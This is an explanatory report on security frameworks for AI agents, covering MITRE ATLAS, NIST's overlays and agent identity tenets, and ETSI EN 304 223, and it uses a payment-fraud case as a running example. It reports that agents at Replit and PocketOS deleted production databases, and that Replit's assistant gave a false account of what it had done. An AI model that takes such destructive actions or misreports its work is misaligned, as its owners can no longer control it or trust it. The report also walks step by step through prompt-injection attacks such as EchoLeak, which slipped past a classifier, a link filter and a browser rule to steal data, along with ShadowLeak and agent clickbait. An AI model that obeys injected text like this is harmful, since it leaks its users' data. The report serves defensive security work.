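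MITRE's data file from late 2025, *Adversarial Threat Landscape for AI Systems*, defines 16 tactics. According to CyberDefenders' *What Is MITRE ATLAS?*, 14 come from ATT&CK and two exist only in ATLAS. Of those two, *AI Model Access* covers the ways an attacker can reach a model, from sending it queries to holding a full copy, and *AI Attack Staging* covers preparation, such as training a substitute model to practise on. In a 2020 exercise, Microsoft's red team, which attacks the company's own systems, used both tactics against an internal model that allocated cloud resources. The team queried the model until it could build a working copy, looked for inputs that the copy mishandled, and used them to make the original approve requests it should have refused.

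The catalogue has grown quickly. MITRE ATLAS (2021) started with 30 techniques and 13 case studies. MITRE ATLAS's *Updates* (2025) counted 66 techniques in September 2025, and Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained* gives 84 for that November. CyberDefenders counted about 101 techniques, or 170 with sub-techniques, and 57 case studies in the release of 27 May 2026. EC-Council, which trains security staff, also counts 35 mitigations. MITRE now publishes monthly, so these totals soon go out of date. Names can also change. *OllamaDrama* (2026), a September paper on attacks against exposed AI servers, lists a tactic called AI Attack Adaptation, apparently the new name for AI Attack Staging. Anyone who cites ATLAS in a contract or test report should state the release.

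### Techniques for agents

In spring 2025, MITRE added techniques for attacking *retrieval-augmented generation* (RAG), in which an application searches a store of documents and adds what it finds to the model's input. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026), which scores security frameworks on their coverage, counts these attacks among the areas that ATLAS covers best. Later in 2025, MITRE added the first 14 techniques and sub-techniques aimed at agents, developed with Zenity, the security company whose staff also coordinate the Agent Control Standard. More followed in 2026. The table gives a selection, with names and numbers from *SoK* (2026), a survey of prompt injection, and Zenity's account of the first 2026 update.

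| Technique | Number | What the attacker does |
|---|---|---|
| AI agent context poisoning | AML.T0080 | Plants material in an agent's memory or conversation thread to steer what it does later |
| AI service API | AML.T0096 | Abuses the interfaces through which agents reach models and other services |
| AI agent clickbait | AML.T0100 | Lures an agent that operates a browser or computer |
| AI agent tool poisoning | AML.T0110 | Tampers with a tool that the agent relies on |
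| Agentic resource consumption | AML.T0034.002 | Makes an agent use up computing resources |

The context poisoning entry dates from 2025 and the AI service API entry from 2026. The clickbait and tool poisoning entries have higher numbers, so they probably came later still. If the furniture maker's agent had saved the fraudster's account number in its notes, that would have been context poisoning.

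An exercise from May 2025 shows how clickbait can work. A researcher built a web page that asked visiting AI agents to press a button to confirm that they were machines. The button copied a command to the clipboard, and the agent then opened a terminal, pasted the command and ran it. The command in the demonstration only opened a calculator, but the same method could have run any other command.

MITRE also gives each technique a maturity level. A technique is "feasible" if it has worked in research, "demonstrated" if it has worked in an exercise against a realistic system, and "realized" if a real attacker has used it.

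### How EchoLeak worked

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant in Word, Excel, Outlook, PowerPoint and Teams. It answers questions by searching the mail and files that its user can read. In January 2025 researchers at Aim Labs, part of the start-up Aim Security, found that an outsider could use this access to extract a company's confidential data by sending an employee one email. They called the flaw EchoLeak, and it is listed in the public register of vulnerabilities as CVE-2025-32711. Fortune (2025), which broke the story, described it as the first known "zero-click" attack on an AI agent, meaning that the victim does not have to click on anything or reply.

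Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, reconstruct the attack from Aim Labs' account:

1. The attacker sends an email that reads like a business request to a human recipient. Microsoft's classifier for injected prompts therefore lets it through.
2. The employee later asks Copilot an ordinary question. Copilot's search finds the email and places it in the model's input, next to internal documents.
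3. The model follows the instructions in the email and picks out the most sensitive details it has in front of it.
4. It writes an answer containing an image whose web address includes those details. Copilot normally strips outside links from answers, but its filter does not recognise the format of this one.
5. The employee's program tries to load the image automatically. A browser rule blocks images from unknown sites, so the address leads to a Microsoft Teams service that the rule allows, and this service contacts the attacker's server. The request itself delivers the data.
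6. The email has also told Copilot not to mention it, so the employee sees at most a broken image.

The attack got past a classifier, a link filter and a browser rule, each of which would have stopped a cruder version. Nothing prevented step 2, which put a stranger's text and the company's confidential files into the same input. Reddy and Gujral classify that step as a breach of least privilege.

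Aim Labs reported the flaw to Microsoft in January 2025. Microsoft began working on a fix in the spring and completed it in May on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. Reddy and Gujral say that Copilot now strips such links and images from outside content, and that Microsoft reportedly added options to keep outside messages away from Copilot in some contexts. The flaw became public on 11 June. Microsoft rated its severity at 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database gives 7.5, as *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes.

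Microsoft knew of no exploitation against customers. Windows Central's *Microsoft Copilot's own default configuration exposed users* reports the company's statement that no attacker had reached users' data. Reddy and Gujral can therefore only mean that EchoLeak worked on a real product when they call it a "real-world" exploit. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about AI security, called the method an extended variant of attacks already seen in a dozen products.

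### The attack in ATLAS terms

The table classifies the stages by ATLAS's definitions, whereas Reddy and Gujral use OWASP's and NIST's categories. The mitigations come from PromptRiskDB, a third-party site with a copy of the ATLAS data from May 2026.

| Stage of EchoLeak | Tactic | Technique | Mitigations in ATLAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| The email's instructions reach the model and it follows them | Execution | LLM Prompt Injection: Indirect (AML.T0051.001) | AI Telemetry Logging; for prompt injection in general, also Generative AI Guardrails |
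| The model picks out confidential data | Exfiltration | LLM Data Leakage (AML.T0057) | Four |
| The image request carries the data out | Exfiltration | LLM Response Rendering (AML.T0077) | None |
| The answer conceals the email's part in it | Defense Evasion | LLM Trusted Output Components Manipulation (AML.T0067) | None |

The attacker prepares by writing text so that a user's later query will find it. ATLAS also lists this step, as Retrieval Content Crafting, one of the techniques from spring 2025.

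Two entries in MITRE D3FEND, a companion catalogue of defences, closely match EchoLeak. *LLM Data Leakage* includes leaks from data sources that a model is connected to. *LLM Response Rendering* describes an image that loads without a click and passes private data to the attacker in its address. That definition doesn't cover the detour through Teams, which was a conventional web weakness in which an attacker gets a trusted server to make a request for them.

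The mitigations are weaker than their names suggest. Guardrails are software that screens a model's inputs and outputs. Microsoft's classifier was a guardrail, and the email got past it. Telemetry logging records inputs and outputs, which helps an investigator afterwards but does not stop the data from leaving. For prompt injection more broadly, PromptRiskDB also groups together usage guidelines, model alignment and tighter agent permissions. Tighter permissions come closest to addressing the fault in step 2.

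PromptRiskDB shows no defence connected to response rendering, the technique that made EchoLeak work without a click. An obvious defence would be to stop the user's program from loading any image whose address the model wrote. PromptRiskDB's entry for *LLM Trusted Output Components Manipulation* also shows no mitigation for the concealment. The harness could list the documents that went into the model's input, without asking the model to name its sources. A later monthly release may fill these gaps. Until then, a team working through ATLAS would correctly identify the decisive stage but find no advice on it.

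### What a security team gains

The simplest benefit of ATLAS is its shared names for attacks. The consultancy Thoughtworks, in *MITRE ATLAS* (2026), reports that without a common vocabulary teams often overlook security risks or reduce them to a checkbox exercise. A company buying an assistant can ask the vendor whether it has tested for AML.T0077, and the vendor's engineers can look up what that means. The names also help distinguish attacks that look alike. In ShadowLeak, another flaw from 2025, hidden instructions in an email made ChatGPT's Deep Research agent search a Gmail inbox and send data to an outside address. The attack began like EchoLeak, but the agent visited the address itself instead of relying on an image, so blocking images alone would not have stopped it.

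*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* points out that because ShadowLeak's outgoing request came from the service's own servers, the user's browser and the company's monitoring software might have no trace of it. CyberDefenders recommends checking which of the techniques the existing logs would reveal. It says most teams find that nobody is recording prompts and tool calls.

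Case studies can serve as scripts for tests. One of them closely resembles the fraud against the furniture maker. In August 2024, researchers from Zenity sent an email to a mailbox that Microsoft 365 Copilot could search, worded so that a search for a supplier's bank details would find it. The email contained the attacker's account number and an injected instruction that made Copilot ignore other sources and present the answer as if it came from a trustworthy document. The furniture maker could have tried the same attack on its own agent, using a harmless account number, before letting the agent handle payments.

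*A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* (2026) recommends combining the two MITRE catalogues in red-team exercises, using ATLAS for the steps that involve the model and ATT&CK for stolen credentials and movement through the network. MITRE is also writing software for these exercises. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) describes playbooks that simulate prompt injection against a company's chatbot and let the tester choose the model. Tests can also show whether a mitigation works, which its listing in ATLAS does not establish. *Automating Generative AI Guidelines* (Wilson, 2025) proposes automated tests of one ATLAS mitigation against prompt injection during application development.

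### What ATLAS leaves to its users

Like the OWASP lists, ATLAS sets no requirements for companies to meet. *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (2025) notes that ATLAS does not prescribe security controls or governance practices, so organisations have to combine it with something that does.

ATLAS also gives no order of priority. A small team can't address all of its roughly 101 techniques at once, and the maturity levels help only a little in choosing among them, because they rank the evidence that an attack works, not the damage it would do to a particular company. MITRE has tried another approach in individual investigations. In February 2026 it mapped incidents involving OpenClaw, a personal agent that people run on their own computers, and looked for "chokepoint" techniques. *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques* (Sundar, 2026)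 describes these as techniques that attackers rely on, so blocking one could interrupt several attacks. However, the chokepoints for OpenClaw may differ from those for a payment agent.

ATLAS does not cover failures that have no attacker. MITRE's definition of every tactic begins with what "the adversary" is trying to do. No adversary was involved when Replit's assistant deleted a production database, so an investigator could use ATLAS's terms to describe the damage but not the cause.

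### Documented attacks and new systems

Cisco also objects that ATLAS relies on documented attacks instead of forward-looking scenarios, and finds gaps in its coverage of image and audio attacks and of coordination between agents. Cisco makes these criticisms while presenting its own framework, but ATLAS does lag behind actual attacks. MITRE's 2025 definition of the Exfiltration tactic still refers to stealing "AI artifacts or other information about the AI system", whereas EchoLeak used an AI system to steal a company's other information.

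The case for using documented attacks is that attackers and researchers reuse what has worked. In November 2023 a researcher extracted conversations from Google's Bard assistant through an image whose web address contained the text. Google's browser rule did not block the request because the researcher had hosted the receiving script on a domain that Google owned. Fourteen months later, EchoLeak used an image and a trusted Microsoft domain in much the same way. Anyone who had tried the Bard attack on Copilot would have been close to finding the flaw without a forward-looking scenario.

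But the catalogue may not have been much help at the time. LLM Response Rendering has a higher number than a technique MITRE added in spring 2025. If MITRE numbers techniques in the order it adds them, it added LLM Response Rendering to ATLAS only after Aim Labs had reported EchoLeak, although the Bard attack had been public for more than a year.

MITRE has since become faster, at least for prominent cases. It published its OpenClaw investigation on 9 February 2026, six days after the date of one of the OpenClaw exercises in its catalogue. But coverage remains uneven. PromptRiskDB's *Indirect* links 13 case studies to indirect prompt injection, and EchoLeak is not among them eleven months after it was disclosed.

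All 13 are exercises by researchers. This weakens Cisco's objection somewhat, because ATLAS can list a technique before criminals have used it. But the number of case studies, like OWASP's counts of advisories, therefore depends on where researchers have looked. If nobody has publicly attacked a new feature of an agent, the agent's owner will find no technique for it in ATLAS. The tactics are still useful, since the owner can ask how someone might get data out through the feature.

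## NIST's risk framework, security control overlays and agent identity rules

ATLAS lists attackers' techniques, but organisations have to find security controls elsewhere. They usually turn to SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue of security controls, which NIST is now adapting to AI. NIST is not a regulator, as Betancourt (2026) points out in *AI Risk Meets Cyber Governance*, and most companies are not legally required to follow its guidance. Several of the documents that would most help the owner of an agent are still drafts or plans.

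Recent NIST documents call AI "super intelligence", or SI. An executive order of 29 September 2026 requires federal agencies to use the new term, and three weeks later NIST changed the title of its project page on control overlays to *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*. Only the vocabulary has changed, and the term covers ordinary AI applications.

### How the documents fit together

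The most general document is the AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF), which NIST published in 2023. It divides AI risk management into four functions. *Govern* means setting policies and deciding who is responsible. *Map* means working out what a system does and whom it affects, *measure* means assessing the risks, and *manage* means acting on them.

Help Net Security's *How to use NIST and ISO frameworks to govern AI agents* (2026) applies the four functions to agents. The owner should approve each agent as carefully as a privileged user, and observe which systems it reaches instead of relying on its design documents. The owner should then rate the agent's risk by its autonomy, the breadth of its permissions and the sensitivity of its data, and be able to revoke permissions immediately, without waiting for a quarterly review.

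Mapping would have shown the furniture maker that its payment agent could edit supplier records. When measuring risk, the company would have rated an agent that reads outside mail and moves money as high-risk. But the framework has no rule against that combination, so the company would still have had to decide for itself to remove the editing tool.

NIST's taxonomy of attacks, AI 100-2, is more specific. It classifies and numbers attacks on machine learning and describes countermeasures. The current edition became final on 24 March 2025, according to NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems* (2025). AI 100-2 overlaps with ATLAS, but NIST also uses the numbered attacks to choose security controls for AI.

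The Cyber AI Profile (IR 8596) builds on NIST's Cybersecurity Framework (CSF), which describes what a company's security programme should achieve under six headings: govern, identify, protect, detect, respond and recover. Farmer (2026), in *NIST Issues Preliminary Draft Of Cyber AI Profile*, explains that the profile brings AI into a programme organised this way. Its three focus areas are securing AI systems, using AI for defence and resisting attackers who use AI. Under "govern", for example, Betancourt reports that the profile recommends that the relevant teams understand which business outcomes depend on AI and can respond when it makes errors. More than 6,500 people joined the group that helped NIST develop the profile.

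| Document | Purpose | Status | Who must follow it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI RMF | Organise the management of AI risks | Published 2023 | No one; voluntary |
| AI 100-2 | Name and classify attacks | Final, March 2025 | No one; a reference work |
| Cyber AI Profile | Add AI to a general security programme | Preliminary draft, December 2025; public draft planned for 2026 | Voluntary for most organisations |
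| SP 800-53 | List security controls for all kinds of systems | Final | US federal agencies; voluntary for most others |
| AI overlays of SP 800-53 | Select and adapt those security controls for AI | One annotated outline, January 2026 | No one yet |
| Agent identity tenets | Guide the design of identity systems for agents | Blog post, October 2026 | No one |

FIPS 200, a mandatory standard for federal systems, requires agencies to select security controls from SP 800-53. Companies have more choice, but they may still feel pressure to follow voluntary guidance. Mondaq's *NIST Releases Draft Framework For AI Cybersecurity, Solicits Public Comment* suggests that regulators and plaintiffs could use the Cyber AI Profile as a benchmark for reasonable care. If they do, a company that ignored the profile might have to explain why after an incident.

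NIST is covering incident response in separate documents. One sets out practices for agents that exceed their instructions, and National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* dates these practices to 16 October 2026. Another is a workshop report, IR 8621, which MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* describes.

### What an overlay does

The controls in SP 800-53 range from passwords to power cables, so NIST also publishes *baselines*, which are starting sets of controls for low-, moderate- and high-impact systems. An overlay adapts a baseline to one kind of system. NIST's *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel*, an August 2025 announcement, defines overlays as fully specified sets of security controls, enhancements (additions that strengthen a basic control) and guidance.

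The project has five proposed use cases, which NIST plans to cover in four volumes after a general introduction, IR 8605.

| Use case | Planned volume | Available in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Using and fine-tuning predictive AI | IR 8605A | Annotated outline |
| Adapting and using generative AI, such as an assistant built on a language model | IR 8605B | No draft |
| Security controls for AI developers | IR 8605C | No draft |
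| Using a single agent | IR 8605D | No draft |
| Using several agents together | IR 8605D | No draft |

The method is the same for every volume. NIST (2026) set it out in the annotated outline for predictive AI, which it issued for a workshop in January:

1. Match the attacks in AI 100-2 with the security controls in SP 800-53 that counter them.
2. Identify the ones that an organisation should already have because they are in the moderate baseline.
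3. Tailor each security control to the use case. NIST can change the wording of the requirement, fill in a value that SP 800-53 leaves open, or add an explanation of how the requirement applies to AI.

The outline covers eleven examples, five of which are in the moderate baseline. NIST adds explanation to all eleven and fills in a value for one, but does not change the wording of any requirement. This helps security teams, who can keep their existing procedures and extend them to models and training data, but it also means that most of the new material is advice on interpreting old requirements. The list is incomplete, and NIST names nearly fifty more candidates.

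The overlays also assume that an organisation already runs a security programme and has implemented the moderate baseline. The furniture maker has probably done neither, and an overlay would be of little use to it until it did both. NIST asked reviewers about this assumption and invited alternatives.

### Three security controls in a hiring tool

In one of the outline's two scenarios, a model scans job applicants' CVs, predicts how well they will do and performs the first screening. The organisation updates the model after interviews and hires. The furniture maker could buy such a tool to recruit joiners.

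**Least privilege (AC-06)** is already in the baseline. NIST explains that it applies to services, models and AI agents as well as people. The organisation has to identify the minimum access each one needs, and should consider giving separate identities to the software that trains the model, the software that runs it and the software that monitors it.

At the furniture maker, the scoring program would have an account that could read new CVs and run the current model, but couldn't replace the model or open staff files. The retraining program would use a different account, with access to past hiring decisions. An assessor could check this by listing the accounts and trying to exceed each one's permissions.

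**Vulnerability monitoring and scanning (RA-05)** is the example in which NIST fills in a value, in this case how often to scan. SP 800-53 tells an organisation to scan for known flaws but lets it decide the frequency. Under the outline, the organisation would scan when the system goes live, after significant changes to the model or its pipeline, and at intervals it chooses according to risk. The scans would have to cover machine learning libraries and stored models, which an ordinary office scan may miss.

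The furniture maker would have to decide whether retraining the model after each hire is a "significant" change. If it decides the retraining isn't significant, scanning at launch and once a year might satisfy the requirement. A stricter company with the same tool might scan every week, and both companies could claim to follow the overlay.

**Detecting unauthorised commands (SI-03(08))** is not in the moderate baseline, so it would be new work for many organisations. NIST wants the software that takes in data to parse the data and check it for system commands, "much in the way that SQL injection attacks are identified". Even a command that cannot run is worth detecting, because the attacker may use the system's response to plan a better attempt.

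This works fairly well for a predictive model that turns a CV into a score, because a database command has a recognisable form and an honest joiner has no reason to include one. It would work much less well for the payment agent, because the fraudster's white line was an ordinary English sentence that a real supplier might also write. NIST therefore cannot simply copy this entry into an overlay for agents.

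### The agent overlays have not appeared

NIST planned to publish the agent volume last. It intended to release drafts of the introduction and the predictive volume by the third quarter of fiscal year 2026 (April to June) and to finish the series in 2027 if resources allowed. When NIST updated the project page on 20 October 2026, the only download was still the January outline. NIST had not published the overlays for single and multiple agents, and it seems to have missed its date for the two earlier volumes.

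An owner who cannot wait could use controls from the outline's longer list of candidates, although NIST chose them for predictive AI. One of them, SI-10(05), restricts inputs to trusted sources and approved formats. It would not have protected the furniture maker, because the invoice with the hidden instructions was an ordinary PDF from the timber supplier's real mailbox. Access enforcement (AC-03) would have worked if the company had first written a rule that the payment agent may not edit supplier records. Event logging (AU-02) would have helped afterwards by recording who changed the account number.

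To choose well among these candidates, an owner needs the knowledge of agents that an overlay should supply. The choice is harder when several agents work together, because one agent can pass a request to another that has wider permissions. SP 800-53 includes controls for enforcing access rules, but the owner still needs a way to know which agent is making a request and on whose behalf.

### Old identity problems in new software

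In February 2026, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation launched the AI Agent Standards Initiative. According to ExecutiveGov, its priorities are industry-led standards, community-driven open-source protocols, and research on agent security and identity. The initiative itself sets no requirements.

In the same month, NIST's cybersecurity centre issued a concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (NIST, 2026). The centre asks how organisations should identify, authenticate and control agents that act with limited supervision (Biometric Update, *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents*). Authentication establishes who or what is making a request, and authorisation determines whether the request is allowed.

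The replies informed NIST's August 2026 blog post *Back to the Future*, which describes bad habits that identity specialists have fought for decades and that are returning with AI agents. People share their own passwords with agents, so nobody can later tell whether the person or the agent acted. Developers give agents long-lived keys and leave copies in configuration files and logs. They grant broad access because narrow access takes longer to set up. They also run agents on their own computers under their own accounts, where the agents can do anything the developers can.

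A protocol called Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession protects against token theft by tying each token to a cryptographic key that the rightful holder keeps secret. The holder sends a fresh proof made with that key with each request, so a thief who has copied only the token cannot use it. In September 2026, NIST (2026) completed guidelines on protecting tokens from theft and misuse.

Other protocols narrow what a token permits. With Rich Authorization Requests, a program can ask for permission to make one particular payment instead of payments in general. Transaction Tokens, a specification still in development, is meant to carry the details of a permission along a chain of agents, so that the permission can narrow at each handover.

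The Coalition for Secure AI's *Agentic Identity and Access Control* (2026) goes further, proposing to bind each agent's short-lived identity to verifiable facts, such as a signature of its current code and model. Other software would check these facts whenever the agent took a critical action. These checks should expose an agent whose code an attacker has altered, as in the LiteLLM compromise. The furniture maker's agent would still pass them, because it was running the code and model the company had installed, and only the text given to the model had changed.

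### The ten tenets

NIST published ten design principles on 27 October 2026, in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026). The post draws on more than 600 responses to the concept paper, according to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*. The principles cover consumer services as well as companies. Together, their requirements would change the furniture maker's Friday payment run as follows.

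| Requirement | In the payment run |
|---|---|
| Each agent has an identity of its own, distinct from the people and systems it works for | The accounts system records "payment agent" and not the finance manager's name |
| Others can trace the agent to whoever launched it | The same record shows that the finance manager started the task |
| Access is minimal, temporary and revocable | The credential covers matched payments, expires on Friday evening, and staff can cancel it sooner |
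| People take part when the stakes rise | The manager approves any unusually large payment |
| What the agent may do is separate from what it decides to try | A program outside the model checks every call against the company's rules |
| A tamper-evident record shows what the agent did | The log is on a system where the agent cannot edit it |

The separation of permission from decision matters most against prompt injection, where NIST's position is that "guardrails alone are insufficient".

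The record protects the owner from an agent's false account of events, such as the one Replit's coding assistant gave. A company with an independent log could check such an account against what the agent did.

### A confused deputy under the tenets

According to Biometric Update, stopping a confused deputy takes a combination of delegation, least privilege, policy separation and deterministic access decisions.

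For example, an employee might ask an agent for everyone's salaries, which the agent may look up but the employee may not. If the agent uses a delegated credential, the personnel database can identify both the employee and the agent acting for them. It allows only what both may do, so it refuses the request.

The payment fraud is harder. The person behind the task is the finance manager, who may well have the right to change suppliers' bank details. The agent has that right too, so delegation alone would let the change through. The company also needs a limit based on the task:

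permitted actions = U ∩ A ∩ T

U is the set of actions that the user may take, A is the set that the agent may take, and T is the set that the current task requires. If the task is to pay the week's matched invoices, changing a bank account is in U and A but not in T. The system therefore refuses the change, which applies least privilege to a single task.

The result still depends on who decides what is in T. If the agent inferred its permissions from the text it read, the white line could lead it to conclude that this week's task included updating an account number. Policy separation prevents this by keeping T in software that never reads the invoice. Because decisions are deterministic, the same request under the same rules always gets the same answer, so the fraudster gains nothing by repeating it.

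A permission system of this kind limits what a deceived agent can do, but the agent can still misuse the permissions it has, as one reader objected under NIST's August post. If the white line contains an instruction to pay the same matched invoice twice, both payments look like part of the task unless the company has also written a rule that it pays each purchase order once. The more closely a company defines T, the more of the work it has to describe in ordinary software, which it may have bought the agent to avoid.

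### Where the technology falls short

NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology do not fully meet every tenet. According to Biometric Update, the project aims to close this gap, and it will demonstrate commercial products in NIST's laboratory and end with a practice guide with example designs and instructions for building them.

Most authorisation systems guard the interfaces through which programs communicate. South, Nagabhushanaradhya and colleagues (2025) warn in *Identity Management for Agentic AI* that an agent controlling a browser or desktop bypasses these checks. If the furniture maker's agent logged in to the accounts website as the finance manager and clicked "edit supplier", the website would attribute the edit to the manager, because it would have no separate identity to check and no task-specific credential to refuse.

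Consumer services have a similar difficulty, because a shop cannot easily tell a customer from the customer's agent if the customer has shared a password with it. NIST says that work on binding agents' credentials to their users is at an early stage. The OpenID Foundation (2026), which develops identity standards, told NIST that both people and agents expect more detailed results from identity infrastructure than it can yet deliver.

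Human approval becomes less reliable when an agent asks too often, because people learn to click "allow" without reading. NIST compares this to attacks in which criminals send login prompts until a tired victim accepts one. As one remedy, NIST mentions a "flight plan", a set of actions that the user approves in advance. This reduces prompts, but the plan has to be narrow enough to exclude a change of bank details.

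The project also has limits. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Seeks Input on AI Agent Identity Standards* reports that the concept paper excludes retrieval-augmented generation, the kind of document search that the EchoLeak attack relied on. The project also does not aim to manage outside agents from untrusted sources, according to Hogan Lovells' *Shaping the future of AI security*, although NIST may add them later. For now, a company whose customers send their own agents to its website will need other guidance.

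### Flexible guidance or requirements that someone can test

In *AI agents pose a risk to internal systems. Can the government help?*, David Soto, security chief at the cybersecurity company Trellix, told IT Brew that the government's efforts on agents were "barely starting". He wants officials to amend existing policies to say how they apply when an agent does the work. As an example of the danger, IT Brew describes an incident in May at PocketOS, a software company for the car trade, where an agent encountered mismatched credentials during a routine task and deleted a production database and its backups. The chief executive said the agent had blanket permission to run deletion commands without confirmation.

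Critics are right that NIST is moving slowly. It announced the overlay project in August 2025 and planned to finish it in 2027. Agents come last, although they can do the most damage on their own and companies have been deploying them throughout. NIST could have covered agents first, but starting with the predictive AI volume let it work out its method on a simpler case.

The outline itself also supports the complaint about vagueness. Its entry on quality metrics, SA-15(01), says that organisations should not deploy models that fail to meet the "organization-defined quality metrics", so each organisation sets its own pass mark. An assessor can check that the furniture maker has a threshold and that its hiring tool meets it, but the outline gives the assessor no basis for saying that the threshold is too low.

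There are good reasons to leave such choices open. A hospital and a furniture maker face different harms, and a number that suits today's models could be meaningless in a year. ExecutiveGov reports that the Information Technology Industry Council, a trade association, has urged governments to adopt risk-based rules that depend on context and to encourage industry-led standards. The council's members have an interest in the outcome because they would have to comply with any stricter rules, but the point about context still holds.

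Another advantage is that security teams already know the existing frameworks. Help Net Security argues that they don't need to start from scratch, because these frameworks already call for an owner, a purpose and a limited scope for each agent. A company that already issues short-lived credentials to its software can extend the practice to agents this month, without waiting for IR 8605D. Similarly, PocketOS didn't need new AI theory to require confirmation before a deletion.

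These arguments justify leaving thresholds to the organisation, but not leaving out tests. Testing whether the permission system refuses a forbidden action is much easier than testing whether a model can resist every possible injection, a hard question whose answer changes with each new model. A tester at the furniture maker could take the agent's credential during a payment task, bypass the model and send a request to change a supplier's bank account, which the accounts system should refuse. This test needs no agreed attack success rate and would still be valid if the company replaced the model.

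NIST could include such tests in the agent overlay or the practice guide and still let each organisation decide which actions to forbid, but it has not yet published either document. An owner can already derive such tests from the tenets, but a customer who asks whether a vendor's agent "follows NIST" has no common set of test results to ask for.

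## Standards an organisation can be assessed against: ETSI EN 304 223 and ISO/IEC 42001

An outsider can check a vendor's claim that it meets a standard written for assessment, whereas a claim that it "follows NIST" is the vendor's description of itself. Two such standards deal specifically with AI. The European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) published EN 304 223 in December 2025 as a baseline of technical provisions, many of which concern the AI application itself, such as what it may access and what its owner logs. ISO/IEC 42001 is an international management system standard that covers how an organisation makes and reviews its decisions about AI. An assessor using the ETSI standard would want to see an AI agent's permissions, while an auditor using ISO/IEC 42001 would want to know who approved them and by what process.

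### From British guidelines to a European standard

The ETSI text began in the UK. In November 2023 the NCSC published guidelines for secure AI development, which 19 international partners endorsed. techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security* credits the guidelines jointly to the NCSC and CISA, the US cybersecurity agency. The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) built on those guidelines. The government wrote the voluntary Code intending to take it to ETSI, a plan that 80% of respondents had endorsed in a 2024 consultation.

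ETSI published the first version of EN 304 223, the technical specification TS 104 223, in April 2025. It had 13 principles and 72 more detailed ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *ETSI Unveils New Baseline Requirements for Securing AI*. The December standard, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (ETSI, 2025), also has 13 principles and 72 provisions, and most of its wording still comes from the UK Code.

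The main change was in the standard's status. National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt the European standard and withdraw any conflicting national standard. Estonia's did so with effect from 31 December 2025. Companies, however, remain free to ignore the standard. A harmonised standard would help a company show that it complies with EU law, but the Estonian catalogue entry, EVS's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), does not link this one to any directive or regulation.

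### Thirteen principles, 72 provisions

ETSI groups the principles into five phases of an application's life. "Shall" marks a requirement and "should" marks a recommendation, so a company can meet the standard without following any provision that contains only "should". The table counts both kinds.

| Phase | Principle | Provisions with "shall" | Provisions with only "should" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | 1. Raise awareness of AI security threats | 4 | 1 |
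| Design | 2. Design for security as well as function and performance | 8 | 1 |
| Design | 3. Evaluate threats and manage risks | 5 | 2 |
| Design | 4. Enable human responsibility | 1 | 4 |
| Development | 5. Identify, track and protect assets | 6 | 1 |
| Development | 6. Secure the infrastructure | 5 | 1 |
| Development | 7. Secure the supply chain | 6 | 0 |
| Development | 8. Document data, models and prompts | 3 | 3 |
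| Development | 9. Test and evaluate | 2 | 4 |
| Deployment | 10. Communicate with end-users and affected entities | 4 | 1 |
| Maintenance | 11. Maintain updates, patches and mitigations | 2 | 2 |
| Maintenance | 12. Monitor behaviour | 1 | 3 |
| End of life | 13. Dispose of data and models properly | 2 | 0 |
| **Total** | | **49** | **23** |

Recommendations outnumber requirements under only three principles: human responsibility, testing and monitoring. These matter most to the owner of an agent, because they concern what the agent does and whether anyone would notice it going wrong. ETSI is much stricter about the supply chain, where every provision contains a requirement. One likely reason for the difference is that companies already know how to vet a supplier, while methods for testing and monitoring models are still changing.

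The standard assigns duties by role. *Developers* create or adapt a model or application. *System Operators* deploy or maintain it. *Data Custodians* decide who may use or change the data it relies on. *End-users* are the employees and consumers who use the model or application, and their only direct duty is to help protect sensitive data. *Affected entities* have no duties.

One company can hold several roles. The furniture maker is a System Operator because it deployed the payment agent, and a Data Custodian because it controls the supplier records. If it adapted the agent itself, it is also a Developer. Large companies can divide these duties among departments, but at the furniture maker one person might be responsible for all three roles.

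### What the provisions mean for the payment agent

The provision most relevant to the invoice fraud makes least privilege a requirement. Developers and System Operators shall ensure that an application's permissions on other systems "are only provided as required for functionality and are risk assessed". An assessor who listed the agent's permissions should have objected to its permission to edit supplier records.

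However, if the vendor sells the agent as a tool that pays suppliers and keeps their records up to date, it could argue that editing records is part of the agent's functionality. ETSI's wording limits access to what the application is for, which is looser than limiting it to the current task.

On **untrusted input**, ETSI requires AI systems to "withstand adversarial AI attacks, unexpected inputs and AI system failure". Nobody who deploys an agent built on a language model can promise this in the literal sense, since contestants hijacked every model in the competition that NIST described. An assessor therefore has to read the requirement as a demand for reasonable effort, but the standard does not specify how low the attack success rate must be for the effort to count as reasonable.

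Another provision requires organisations to "apply checks and sanitisation to data and inputs when designing the model". Sanitisation means cleaning data to remove errors and malicious content. Under this wording, organisations carry out the checks when they design the model and when they later revise it, but the hostile invoice arrived while the agent was running.

The introduction to ETSI EN 304 223 names indirect prompt injection as one reason AI needs its own security standard, but none of the 72 provisions mentions it. The provision on threat modelling gives three examples of attacks specific to AI: data poisoning and two ways of extracting information about a model's training data. Since these are only examples, an assessor can still expect a threat model to include indirect prompt injection, but a company that works through the provisions line by line may not think of it.

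The standard sensibly requires Developers to tell System Operators about any threat they cannot resolve, and System Operators to pass this on to End-users. The vendor would therefore have had to warn the furniture maker about injection, and the furniture maker would have had to warn its finance manager. A manager who knew that an invoice could steer the agent might well have asked why the agent could edit bank details.

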